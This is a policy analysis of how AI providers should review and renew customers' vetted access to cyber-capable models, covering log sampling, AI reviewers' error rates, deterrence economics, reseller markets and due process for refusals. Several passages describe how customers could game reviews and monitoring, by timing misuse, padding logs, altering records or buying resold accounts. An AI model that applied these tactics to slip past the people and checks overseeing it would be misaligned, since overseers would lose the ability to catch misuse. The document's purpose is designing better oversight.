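### AI models as reviewers

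An AI model could read all 100,000 of the bank's sessions, which would remove the sampling problem. If it recognised nine of the ten bad sessions and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 good ones, it would produce about 109 flags, nine of them correct. A person could check them all in less than four hours, which would be a far better use of time than reading 300 sessions at random.

But the provider couldn't judge the bank by its number of flags. An innocent bank of the same size would produce about 100, and roughly one innocent bank in five would produce 109 or more by chance, so somebody would have to read the flagged sessions. Ten thousand customers of this size would produce about a million flags, and reading those sessions would take about 33,000 hours.

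Nobody appears to have published error rates for an AI model that reviews a customer's whole log. The closest figures are for individual requests. Anthropic's 99 percent figure for the filter it trained after the June 2026 shutdown covers one technique the company already knew about, so it doesn't show how often the filter would catch a new one.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) examines whether AI guardrails take account of a user's permission to do something, a problem closer to a renewal review. In one experiment, two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 judged 160 test requests, 80 of them lawful. The researchers changed how the models had to answer, for example by asking for only a decision or for the policy requirements and evidence as well. They counted how many lawful requests the models started or stopped approving after each change. A provider should similarly test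 the exact instructions it gives an AI reviewer, as well as the model.

A test in which half of the requests are lawful is useful for comparing instructions, but it does not resemble a customer's log. It is also too small to measure rare errors. Even if a model made no mistakes on 80 lawful requests, its false positive rate could still be nearly 4 percent by the rule of three, which would mean almost 4,000 wrong flags for the bank. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a provider would need about 3,000 ordinary sessions that it knows are innocent, with no false alarms.

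An AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of misuse as the filters that screened the original requests, especially if the provider trained both on the same examples.

### What a review is likely to catch

The table below combines the sampling problem with human error, assuming that a person reads 300 randomly chosen sessions out of a customer's 100,000 and misses 30 percent of the bad ones among them. The 30 percent comes from the mammogram study, so it is only a stand-in for a log reviewer's real miss rate.

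| Bad sessions in the log | Chance that the sample includes one | Chance that the reviewer recognises one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 88% |
| 100 | 26% | 19% |
| 10 | 3% | 2% |

A review is therefore likely to catch a customer that sells its access to criminals who use it every day. It will probably also catch a hospital that suddenly starts writing exploits for power stations, because software can detect such an obvious change without a random sample. Misuse that lasts for months is also easier to find, since some of it will be in the text the provider still has and victims have time to complain.

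If a Larkfield tester carried out an attack over a single weekend in October, a review would probably miss it, even if the provider still had the text in June. The attack would add only a few sessions to a log full of similar ones.

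## How customers behave when they know a review is coming

A review that would probably miss Larkfield's weekend attack might still prevent it, if the risk of losing access deters the tester. Customers can also respond in less welcome ways, such as by behaving well only in the month the reviewer can see.

### When the threat of losing access is enough

Suppose a customer could gain *g* by misusing a model once, and that renewal is worth *V* to it. Monitoring catches the misuse at the time with probability *q*. If monitoring misses it, the renewal review catches it with probability *p*. Either way, the customer loses its renewal. The overall chance of a catch is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, so a customer that cares only about money will behave if

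(*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*) × *V* > *g*.

In an invented example, a security firm could sell a flaw in a client's system for $100,000 and values renewal at $400,000. Monitoring catches 10 percent of misuse, and the review catches 30 percent of the rest (*p* = 0.3). The chance of being caught is then 37 percent and the expected loss is $148,000, more than the firm would make from the sale. If the provider has deleted the text before the review, *p* is zero and the expected loss falls to $40,000, so the misuse becomes profitable.

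To deter this firm, a review needs to catch only one in six of the cases that monitoring missed, provided the records still exist.

Wrongful refusals weaken the threat, because a customer that might lose its access anyway has less to gain from honesty. If the provider refuses innocent customers with probability *f*, the expected loss from misuse falls to (0.37 − *f*) × *V*. With *f* at 2 percent, the loss is $140,000, which is still enough to deter the firm from selling the flaw. With *f* at 15 percent, it is $88,000, and the firm would gain more by selling it.

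The formula leaves out prosecution and lawsuits, which probably worry a real company more than losing a model. It also treats the customer as one person, but a Larkfield tester who sells a flaw keeps all the money while the whole firm loses access. A thief using a stolen login has nothing to lose at renewal, though the login's owner has a reason to guard it. A foreign intelligence service may value a way into a power grid far more than any renewal.

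### The last term

If a customer doesn't expect to renew, *V* is zero and no review can deter it, however accurate. A customer might not renew because it is closing, or because a downloadable model has become good enough for its work. Such a customer also won't apply for renewal, so a provider that reviews only applicants will never look at the customer's records.

Suppose a firm plans to keep its access for three one-year terms. Each term is worth $200,000 in honest work and offers one chance to make $100,000 from misuse. In the third year the firm has no renewal to lose, so it takes that chance, which makes the year worth $300,000. Misuse in the second year would put that $300,000 at risk. With a 37 percent chance of losing it, the firm would lose $111,000 on average, more than the $100,000 it would make, so it waits. It waits in the first year for the same reason. The provider therefore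 sees two clean reviews before the misuse happens.

Providers can create last terms by accident. If a company announces in January that it will close a tier in June, customers in that tier know that good conduct will no longer earn them a renewal there. An employee who has resigned is also in a last term, even if the firm plans to renew for years. Larkfield could easily deal with that risk by removing access on the day someone gives notice.

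A provider could also review the records of customers that leave. This would deter misuse only if the provider could still act on what it found, for example by telling the victim and the police or by keeping a deposit. If the review had a 37 percent chance of catching misuse, the deposit would have to exceed about $270,000 to outweigh a $100,000 gain, which is more than many small firms could afford to tie up.

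### Air monitors that run one day in six

Many of the monitors that check particulate pollution under the US Clean Air Act run only one day in six, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used 13 years of satellite measurements to compare the air on monitored days with the air on the other five.

Particulate pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because Zou found no gap around sites with daily monitoring, and the gap disappeared after a monitor was retired. Local governments may have helped create the gap, since cities were 10 percent more likely to issue public air quality warnings on monitored days.

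A yearly review that reads one month of text is like a pollution monitor that runs one month in twelve, on a schedule the customer knows. A tester can postpone a request more easily than a factory can stop a production line, so the gap between monitored and unmonitored periods could be wider for AI. Zou found large gaps where local industry could adjust its output, for example in areas with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity. But the gap also depended on having something to hide, and most AI customers, like counties with clean air, have little to hide.

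In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 American air pollution monitors for shutdowns on days when local governments had forecast bad air, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City had a sampling rate 33 percent lower on days with a pollution alert. Customers who store their own usage logs could also stop recording when it suits them, so a reviewer should check when the gaps in a log occur as well as how many there are.

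### Hospitals and nursing homes

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of those admitted during inspections, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of the others. In major teaching hospitals the rates were 5.93 and 6.41 percent.

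The difference is small, but it was larger than 99.5 percent of the differences found when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random. It isn't clear what the staff did differently, because infections and other measures of safety did not change significantly. The hospitals couldn't prepare for a date they didn't know, so the improvement seems to have come from being watched. An AI provider, by contrast, can read the logs it holds without the customer noticing, so the review wouldn't change how the customer behaves that week.

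Nursing homes get no notice of inspections either, but they can roughly predict them. Inspectors must visit at least once every 15 months, and 74 percent of inspections take place 40 to 60 weeks after the last one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, used payroll and patient records to measure how much effort each home put into care. Effort was low in the middle of the cycle and rose as the next inspection became likely. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. For-profit homes responded more strongly than non-profit ones.

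Effort also stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors might return to check that the home had fixed its problems. A provider that finds a problem at renewal could get a similar benefit by telling the customer it will check again within a few months.

Gandhi and colleagues then simulated other schedules. They estimated that the present inspections save 886 lives a year compared with having none. Inspecting just as often but at unpredictable times would save 10 percent more lives, the same gain as holding 10 percent more inspections on the present pattern, but regulators would have 2.7 percent less information about the quality of homes in an average week. Inspections on fixed dates would save 12.9 percent fewer lives than the present ones and give regulators less than 1 percent more information.

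Homes also bring in extra staff while inspectors are there. Huang and Hirth found that staffing in Oklahoma homes rose by 6.3 percent during inspections between 2007 and 2012. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) describes a similar rise in national payroll records, which ends when the inspectors leave. According to McKnight's *Staggering 75 of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, David Grabowski, one of the researchers, suggested that inspectors should know whether the staffing they see is typical. Someone reading Larkfield's log for June would likewise need to compare it with earlier months.

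Nursing homes' behavior around inspections is a good guide to carelessness among AI customers, but a poorer guide to deliberate misuse. Closing old accounts and checking that every test has a contract take work all year, as good nursing does, and a busy firm might let both slide until shortly before its review. A nursing home that hires more staff just before an inspection does give better care that week, but a firm that stole details of a security flaw months before its review can't undo the theft by behaving well when the review comes.

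### Whether to announce a review

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compared exams with speed traps. Drivers slow down only on the watched stretch of road if police announce where it is. If police keep it secret, drivers face a small risk everywhere, which may slow them down on the whole road or on none of it. Lazear concluded that secrecy works better when monitoring is cheap enough to make the risk worth worrying about. When monitoring is very expensive, it is better to announce the place so that drivers at least slow down there. By the same reasoning, a teacher should announce exactly what is on the test when students find learning hard, because a vague threat would not get them to study at all.

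The firm that could sell a flaw for $100,000 is an example of this in AI access. In the table, monitoring still catches 10 percent of misuse. A reviewer who reads a month's records soon after the month ends catches 30 percent of the misuse that monitoring missed that month.

| Months the provider reads | Expected loss from misuse in June | Expected loss from misuse in any other month |
|---|---|---|
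| June, announced | $148,000 | $40,000 |
| One month, chosen at random | $49,000 | $49,000 |
| Seven months, chosen at random | $103,000 | $103,000 |

If a provider has only enough staff to read one month of a firm's usage, choosing that month at random would deter nobody. Announcing that it will read June would deter misuse in June, but the firm could wait until July. Reading seven randomly chosen months would deter misuse all year. If the reviewers caught 60 percent of misuse instead of 30 percent, four months would be enough.

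A provider that can't read every customer's records closely could choose some customers at random, tell them they've been chosen, and read theirs closely for a year. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed that random police crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for a similar reason, and found support for their theory in Belgian traffic data. Customers who weren't chosen would have little to fear from a review that year.

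Reviews also give the provider information, which can change when they should happen. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that pays to inspect a firm. The firm's quality changes over time and depends partly on effort the regulator can't see. If the regulator mainly wants to know how good the firm is, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because little is likely to have changed soon after the last inspection.

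If the regulator mainly wants the firm to keep trying, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit every day no matter how recent the last one was. The firm then never has a safe period to relax. When both aims matter, the best policy in the model starts with a fixed period without inspections after each inspection. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and the rest at random times.

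The model assumes that an inspection reveals the firm's quality on that day. If usage logs lasted for the whole term and reviewers could read all of them, a review in June would show misuse from October just as clearly as recent misuse, and customers could do little to game a fixed review date. Part of the case for surprise reviews therefore depends on providers deleting most of the text.

### A fixed date with surprise audits

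A provider can check some things at a fixed expiry date and others through surprise audits. A customer needs time to gather details of its ownership, its list of users and the contracts behind its work, and letting it prepare does no harm. It is better to check conduct at random throughout the term, while the text of the customer's usage still exists. Larkfield would know that its grant ends on 30 June, but not which weeks of its usage a reviewer will read before then.

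The audits would have to continue through the last weeks of the term, and the provider should read some of the final month's records after access ends. Otherwise Larkfield could treat June as safe from review once it had sent in its renewal form. A computer should choose the audit dates at random, because a manager asked to do so would probably avoid auditing the same firm twice in a row, and Larkfield could then expect no audit for a while after each one.

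It is harder to surprise a customer who holds the records, because the auditor has to ask for them. The customer then knows that an audit is happening and has some time to alter or remove records. A deadline of a day or two for handing them over would help, as would the stored codes that reveal altered or missing text. The customer also learns when the audit is over, so the chance of another one the following week should stay just as high as before.

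Honest customers may reasonably dislike random reviews, because they would be agreeing to let someone read their ordinary work at any time, even when nothing had been flagged. Having software read the sample first would reduce the intrusion, but a person should still read some of it.

### What customers may do instead

Honest and dishonest customers will sometimes respond to a review in the same way, so a reviewer shouldn't treat every change in behavior near the review date as a sign of guilt.

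| Response | Who might do it | What the provider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving well near the date | Careless customers and some misusers | A last month that looks unlike the others |
| Heavy use before expiry | Anyone who expects a refusal | A jump in requests in the final weeks |
| Padding the log with harmless work | Misusers | More requests with no obvious business reason |
| Moving sensitive work elsewhere | Misusers and customers worried about privacy | Special access that nobody uses |
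| Avoiding legitimate tasks that look suspicious | Honest customers | Probably nothing |

A hospital that fears its access won't be renewed might test all its systems in the last two weeks of its grant, much as Samsung and SK Hynix spent more on their Chinese plants when their licences looked uncertain. An early decision on renewal would remove most of the reason to hurry. A limit on requests in the final weeks would also prevent a rush, but it would restrict a hospital that was about to lose access just when it needed the model most.

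Customers can make bad sessions harder to find by random sampling if they pad their usage with harmless ones. If 1,000 of a customer's 100,000 sessions are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If the customer adds 900,000 harmless sessions, the chance falls to 26 percent. The customer has to pay for the extra usage. A reviewer can also reduce the effect by sorting sessions by type of work and sampling the sensitive ones separately.

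When a customer moves risky work to another provider or to a downloaded model, the log makes the customer look safer than they are. The provider may count this as a success because its records show less misuse. Work also disappears from the log when a bank moves its most confidential testing to its own computers for good reasons. The reviewer could ask where the work went but couldn't check the answer from the log.

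Nobody appears to have measured how often honest users avoid useful work for fear of a review, but they have some reason to be nervous. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). Many of the failed appeals may have come from people who broke the rules, so the low success rate doesn't establish the article's claim that Anthropic would rather ban innocent people than miss a guilty one. The successful appeals amount to about 0.4 percent of the bans, though some innocent users probably never appealed.

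These bans cover all of Anthropic's users, most of whom never went through vetting, but they could still lead a vetted customer to avoid requests that look suspicious. If a hospital's security team stopped asking the model to prove that a flaw was exploitable because such requests look bad in a log, it might leave the flaw unpatched. Customers would have less reason to hold back if they could register an unusual test in advance and get written confirmation that it was within their approved purpose.

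### Resold access and replacement accounts

The threat of refusal is much weaker if the customer can easily get access again. In October 2026, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reported that brokers were reselling account tokens to users in China, where Claude is officially blocked. In The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of a Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude. Middlemen constantly look for new accounts to replace the ones Anthropic blocks, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026).

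For a reseller, *V* is the cost of a replacement account. If that is $500, a 37 percent chance of losing the account costs $185 on average, so almost any misuse is profitable. Better reviews can't fix this, because a reseller who was certain to be caught would still lose only $500.

Attackers seem to benefit from this market. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post about attackers' use of AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It did not estimate how much each contributed, and attackers would still have the open models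 if every reseller were closed down.

The reports from China and Russia appear to concern ordinary accounts, which are quick to open. Access granted for penetration testing is harder to replace, because gathering what a new application requires could take months. Strict vetting at the start therefore makes the threat of refusing renewal more effective, because it is harder to start again under another name. Checks on owners and directors also matter, because without them a banned firm could return as a new company with the same people.

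A firm that loses its grant might buy access from a vetted customer that still has one. The provider could notice this at renewal, for example if a firm of twelve people has the usage expected of fifty. Random audits could reveal it sooner. The seller has a lot to lose if it is caught, unlike a broker who uses disposable accounts.

### When the reviewer profits from renewal

Providers also respond to incentives. Vedomosti estimated that Anthropic received up to $2.3 billion from grey-market users. BFM.ru's *«Серые» пользователи Claude принесли Anthropic более 2 млрд долларов* (2026) noted that this money counts towards the company's income until it filters out the violators. Anthropic gives up some of this revenue by banning millions of accounts, but it would have earned more by searching for violators more slowly. A lenient renewal review would also bring in more money.

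Suppose a review flags a customer, and past experience suggests a 4 percent chance that it is guilty. A guilty customer would do $5 million of harm in the next year, so the expected harm is $200,000. The provider expects to bear a tenth of that, or $20,000, in legal costs and lost business, and it earns $100,000 a year from the customer. Renewal is therefore profitable for the provider, but outsiders bear the other $180,000 of expected harm and have no say in the decision.

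The provider may bear far more than a tenth if the case becomes public. A serious attack traced to a vetted customer could bring another order like the one that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. That prospect could make a provider too strict with small customers, whose fees hardly matter to it. It is more likely to be lenient with a large bank that also uses the ordinary models across its business, because the bank might cancel its whole contract if refused in the cyber programme.

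The best evidence on reviewers' conflicts of interest comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing the work. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it.

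For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy. False reports that a factory met the limit fell by about 80 percent, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the effect of each one is hard to determine.

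Most of these changes would be easy to copy inside an AI company. The company could assign each renewal to a reviewer at random, keep the sales team out of the decision, and have a second person repeat some of the reviews without seeing the first result. It could pay reviewers partly for accuracy on planted cases whose answers it knows, but it should not pay them by the number of renewals they finish or refuse. The comparison with Gujarat is imperfect because a regulator oversaw the auditors there, while an AI company's reviewers work for the business that earns the fees.

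The comparison with Gujarat's auditors is closer for outside assessors. If Larkfield hired an assessor to read its records, the assessor would be in the same position as a Gujarat auditor who hoped for more work next year. The provider could instead choose the assessor and pay the fee from a fund that every customer in the tier pays into.

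## What a customer is owed when renewal is refused

Even a reviewer with no stake in the fees will sometimes turn down an innocent customer. What that customer can demand depends partly on how its access ended. If a provider revokes a grant in March that was due to run until June, it takes back three months of promised access, and the customer will expect to hear why. A customer whose grant runs until June and isn't renewed has received all the access it was promised.

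The main cybersecurity programmes publish no end date, but a vetted programme in biology already has fixed terms. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) lists approvals under Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program at 365 days, or about 182 days for high-risk use. Her data don't include what a customer must show to renew.

### Four American cases

In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia moved to suspend an uninsured clergyman's driving licence after a five-year-old girl cycled into the side of his car. He needed the car to reach the three rural communities he served, and the state refused to consider whether the accident was his fault. The Supreme Court ruled that a licence, once issued, may become essential to earning a living, and that Georgia could not suspend his without first holding a hearing on whether a court might reasonably find him liable.

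David Roth had a one-year contract, ending in June 1969, to teach at a state university in Wisconsin. The university told him that it would not rehire him and gave no reason. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution required neither a reason nor a hearing, because his contract promised him nothing after June. The university's own rules allowed some kind of review for teachers dismissed during the year, but not for those whose contracts ran out. They did require the university to tell teachers by 1 February whether it would rehire them, which left those it refused about five months to find other work.

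The Court added that Roth might have had a stronger claim if the university had accused him of something like dishonesty, since that could stop others from hiring him. An AI provider that put refused customers on a list shared with other providers would do similar damage, so it would owe them a fuller hearing than a provider that privately let a grant lapse.

The Court decided *Perry v. Sindermann* on the same day. Robert Sindermann had taught at a Texas junior college for four years on one-year contracts and had publicly disagreed with its regents. When the college did not renew his contract, the Court ruled that he should have the chance to prove that it was punishing him for his criticism, which would be unlawful even if he had no right to renewal. He should also have the chance to prove that the college's practices had created an understanding that good teachers stayed. The college had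 written in its faculty guide that it wanted teachers to feel they had permanent tenure while their work was satisfactory. If he proved there was such an understanding, he would be entitled to a hearing, but not to his job.

Holders of security clearances have less protection. Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval submarine facility after the Navy denied him a clearance, largely because of his criminal record. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance. The board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but could not review its judgement of the risk. Since 1995, however, an executive order has generally entitled people who are refused a clearance to written reasons, as far as national security allows, and a chance to reply. They can also appeal to a panel of at least three people,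 two of them from outside the security field. The government can evidently explain many refusals without giving up control over its secrets.

A government that licensed access to AI models would have to decide which of these positions its licence holders were in. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how US courts might treat a law requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model. They consider the due process concerns negligible, but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A law on customers' access would need the same definition, which should also cover the end of the term.

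### What a private provider owes

These constitutional rules bind governments, but OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, so their duties to a customer come mainly from the contract. A customer is owed very little under a contract that lets the provider end access at its sole discretion and doesn't mention renewal, although courts in many US states expect a company to use such discretion in good faith.

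Anthropic's Specialized Access is a less certain case because Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. If an official in effect vetoed a renewal, the customer could argue that the government made the decision and owes them an explanation. After *Egan*, a court might be reluctant to examine the reason closely.

Legislatures can also give a private company's customers more protection. Under the Petroleum Marketing Practices Act of 1978, an oil company can refuse to renew a petrol station's franchise only on grounds listed in the act, and normally must give 90 days' written notice with its reasons. Congress worried that oil companies could use the threat of non-renewal to control station owners who had built up a business under one brand. No similar law appears to cover access to AI models.

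### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer now

| | OpenAI Daybreak, for individuals | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Names the requirement if security settings or a paid plan lapse, but gives no details of identity checks | Emails a decision, with no published promise of reasons |
| Trying again | Another attempt at verification if the system offers one | A new application after seven days |
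| Changing the decision | Support staff cannot override it | No appeal described on the programme's help page |
| Mistaken blocks on single requests | Report to support | A form that goes to the safeguards team |

OpenAI's verification error in 2026 shows that approved users who lose access through a provider's mistake may have to meet stricter requirements to get it back. OpenAI told the Blue users it had cut off, "This was our error", but it judged their new applications under its current requirements rather than the ones they had already met. For example, existing users had until October to get a physical security key, while someone who had to reapply might have needed one immediately.

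OpenAI may have had a good reason to remove access first. If the fault had let people through without a proper identity check, OpenAI couldn't know which of them were who they claimed to be. But it could have given everyone a week to verify again and then removed those who failed. Some unverified people would have kept access to the less dangerous of the two tiers for another week, but the rest would have avoided an interruption they hadn't caused.

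The rule that support staff cannot override a verification decision makes sense, because an impostor would otherwise only have to persuade one employee. It becomes a problem when nobody else can correct a mistake either. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher described passing the identity check and then receiving a message that his identity could not be verified. The website told him to try again, but a support employee replied that the programme did not allow retries or appeals. He said that a colleague on the same team had got through after several attempts on different devices. He thought he had caused the problem by mistakenly applying as an organisation first, which a person with access to his file could probably have settled in minutes. This is one applicant's account, and according to its current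 help page, OpenAI does allow another attempt where the system offers one.

Anthropic makes refused applicants wait only seven days before reapplying, and recommends that they reapply when something has changed or they have stronger evidence. They also keep any lower tier they have been granted. But an applicant that doesn't know why it was refused can only guess which evidence to strengthen. The seven-day rule is written for applicants who are not approved, so it is unclear whether it covers a customer whose existing grant Anthropic has withdrawn.

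Customers get more help with a single blocked request. In its September approval email, Anthropic told users to check that they were signed in to the approved organisation and that the work was not prohibited. If they still thought the block was a mistake, they could send the details through a form for staff to review. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule, but Anthropic can suspend or terminate access on suspicion of a violation. Anthropic does hear some appeals, since its *Identity verification on Claude* lists reviewing an appeal as a reason for staff to consult identity records. A customer refused renewal would need a route at least as clear as the one for a blocked prompt.

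### A hospital under attack

Suppose a hospital's access to a model ends at midnight on a Friday. The administrator who handled renewals left last month, and her successor sent in the forms only four days before the deadline, although the provider's reviews take two weeks. At eight that evening, criminals begin encrypting the hospital's files. Its security team uses the model to analyze the malware and work out which machines it has reached, but loses access at midnight.

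The hospital was careless with its paperwork, but nothing suggests that it is dangerous. It can still use public models, which Anthropic recommends for reviewing code, fixing known problems and sorting alerts, but it has lost help with malware, which it needs most. Even if it wins the renewal on Monday, it could wait another week for full access, because access to Mythos on cloud platforms starts about five business days after approval and the provider might treat the hospital as a new applicant.

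The provider could have prepared for this in several ways.

| Response | What the hospital keeps | Risk left open |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grace period of 14 days | Everything | Customers who are late on purpose get it too |
| Drop to a lower tier | Whatever that tier allows | Misuse within the lower tier, and a hospital without the right tool |
| Emergency extension of 72 hours | Everything, once somebody approves it | False emergencies, impostors and unanswered phones |

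With one-year terms, a 14-day grace period would give misusers little extra access. If 50 of a provider's 1,000 customers renew late each year and use all 14 days, together they get 700 days of unreviewed access. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is misusing the model, and late customers are no more likely to be misusers than the rest. On average, misusers would then gain less than one day of access per year between them. A misuser who renewed late on purpose would gain 14 days on top of the 365 it already had. With 30-day terms, the same grace period would lengthen access by almost half. The provider should deny the grace period to any customer with a serious flag still under investigation.

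A lower tier would work well for a penetration testing firm. If it dropped from Red Team Access to Defense Access, it could still analyse malware and respond to incidents. The hospital probably has only Defense Access, because Anthropic considers that tier suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. Its next step down is the public version, which blocks much of the work it needs to do that night.

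An emergency extension needs a person on duty at midnight who can tell a real emergency from a false one. The criminals may also be inside the hospital's accounts, and an extension would then give them the model too. OpenAI makes individual users who recover an account with a recovery key wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner time to notice a theft but would be far too long during an attack. A provider could instead phone a contact it had recorded before the attack, restore access for a few named people on clean devices, and watch their usage closely for three days.

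The grace period is best for this hospital because it works even if nobody answers the phone. Emergency extensions are more useful for customers that have used up their grace period. If the hospital had applied on time and the provider was late, the case for full access would be even stronger. US law already protects holders of federal licences in that position.

### Building on access that may end

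Even with a grace period, a security team may hesitate to train its staff on a model and cancel its older tools if it could lose access in a year. If many customers hesitated, defenders would benefit less from the best models, which would defeat much of the purpose of giving them special access.

Customers already risk losing access, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to withdraw it. A one-year grant that the provider promised to end early only for listed reasons would be safer to build on than an open-ended grant without that promise. But a provider that added an expiry date and kept all its existing powers would make its customers less secure. It should therefore give them something in return, such as a decision 60 days before the grant ends and a commitment to renew unless it finds one of the published grounds for refusal.

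### Paperwork and small organisations

Preparing a renewal takes roughly the same work for a small firm as for a large one. If it takes 30 hours, that is ten hours per tester at a firm with three testers and 24 minutes per tester at a bank with 75.

Small firms may also have more to prove. A testing firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access needs only one proof, which can be a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident response teams, or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these has to supply four kinds of evidence, including proof that at least two of its testers hold offensive security certificates. A skilled tester working alone could therefore be refused because she has no certified colleague, unless she had a recent public credit. Other programmes are hard to enter without an existing relationship with the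 provider. Customers request an application for OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* through their account representative, and a small laboratory may not have a representative.

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, studied ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing power. She expected many hidden requirements for applicants but found only three. The programmes were vaguer about what happened after an award. Six did not state how long access lasted, and seven did not report whether anyone used it or what came of it.

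She also followed one award at an American university, where she was the researcher in charge. The provider had granted her team 25 seats, but university policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked for permission to use the model with public or unrestricted scientific information. The system created a ticket, but she had received no substantive answer 18 days later, and still had none when she published the paper.

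One case can't show how common such delays are, and she was waiting for a first approval, not a renewal. But 18 days is about 5 percent of a one-year term and 10 percent of a six-month one. If a university required a new approval at each renewal, a researcher could lose access because of her own employer even after the provider had agreed to continue. Lavinda wants universities to publish who makes the decision, what evidence they need, how long they expect to take and how to appeal.

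Providers can reduce the work by sending customers a form with last year's answers filled in and asking only what has changed. They can also grant longer terms for less dangerous access. A small firm that writes exploits still has to account for its work, because a firm of three can do as much damage with the model as a firm of 300.

### Critics and competitors

After Sindermann fell out with his college's regents, the college could remove him without a dismissal by waiting for his contract to end. A provider could treat a security researcher the same way after she published an embarrassing flaw in its safeguards, and she would find it hard to prove why it had refused to renew her access. If grants expire by default, the provider can punish a critic by doing nothing. An open-ended grant also gives the provider power over her, but it has to act to use that power, and people may ask why it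 acted when it did.

Customers that compete with their provider are also vulnerable. OpenAI sells its own security products, so some firms that depend on its models may also be its rivals. A firm that wants to use its Anthropic access to serve clients must get separate approval for each service or product, and explain how it works and what customers receive. Anthropic has good safety reasons to ask, but the answers could also help a provider planning a similar product.

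The power to decide who gets access has wider effects when a government influences it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) criticises the administration for keeping its framework for releasing advanced models secret. The article, by the think tank's technology policy chief Adam Conner, warns that the government could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. Conner presents these as possibilities, not as things that have happened. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants disclosure and court review to be mandatory for any such order.

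Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a late June essay by a former White House official who was about to join OpenAI, complains more practically that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He thought that officials themselves did not know what would satisfy them, so they would refuse every public release until they had a standard. That prediction was too strong, since the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch within about two weeks. Both writers were discussing model releases and had the June order against Anthropic in mind, but a renewal reviewer without clear criteria would have the same reason to refuse, and nobody could blame the reviewer for an attack by a customer who no longer had access.

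Publishing the grounds for refusal would limit a provider's power to refuse renewal, especially if its contracts stated that criticism and lawful competition were not valid grounds. The provider could also publish how many renewals it refused each year and how many refusals it reversed on appeal. If these figures showed that it refused 2 percent of its customers overall but 20 percent of those selling rival products, people could ask it to explain the difference.

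### The minimum for a fair refusal

A customer needs to know the renewal criteria before the term begins so that it can keep the right records. A criterion like "unacceptable risk" is too vague to help anyone prepare. If the criterion is "tested a system without written permission from its owner", Larkfield, the twelve-person testing firm, knows to keep its contracts.

The provider should then describe its evidence in enough detail for the customer to answer. Suppose a reviewer finds that on 9 May Larkfield attacked the network of a clinic that is not on its client list. Larkfield can do little but deny the charge if the provider mentions only "suspicious activity". If the provider gives the date and the target, Larkfield can send the contract it signed in April and forgot to report, and the reviewer can confirm it with the clinic. This detail matters more when misuse is rare, because most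 flagged customers may then be innocent.

The appeal should be heard by someone outside the sales team who did not make the first decision and has the power to reverse it. The provider also needs to meet deadlines, such as giving its decision 60 days before expiry, allowing the customer two weeks to appeal, and answering the appeal within another two. A customer that lost its appeal would then have about a month to move its work elsewhere. But a customer caught selling access to criminals should lose its own access at once and appeal afterwards.

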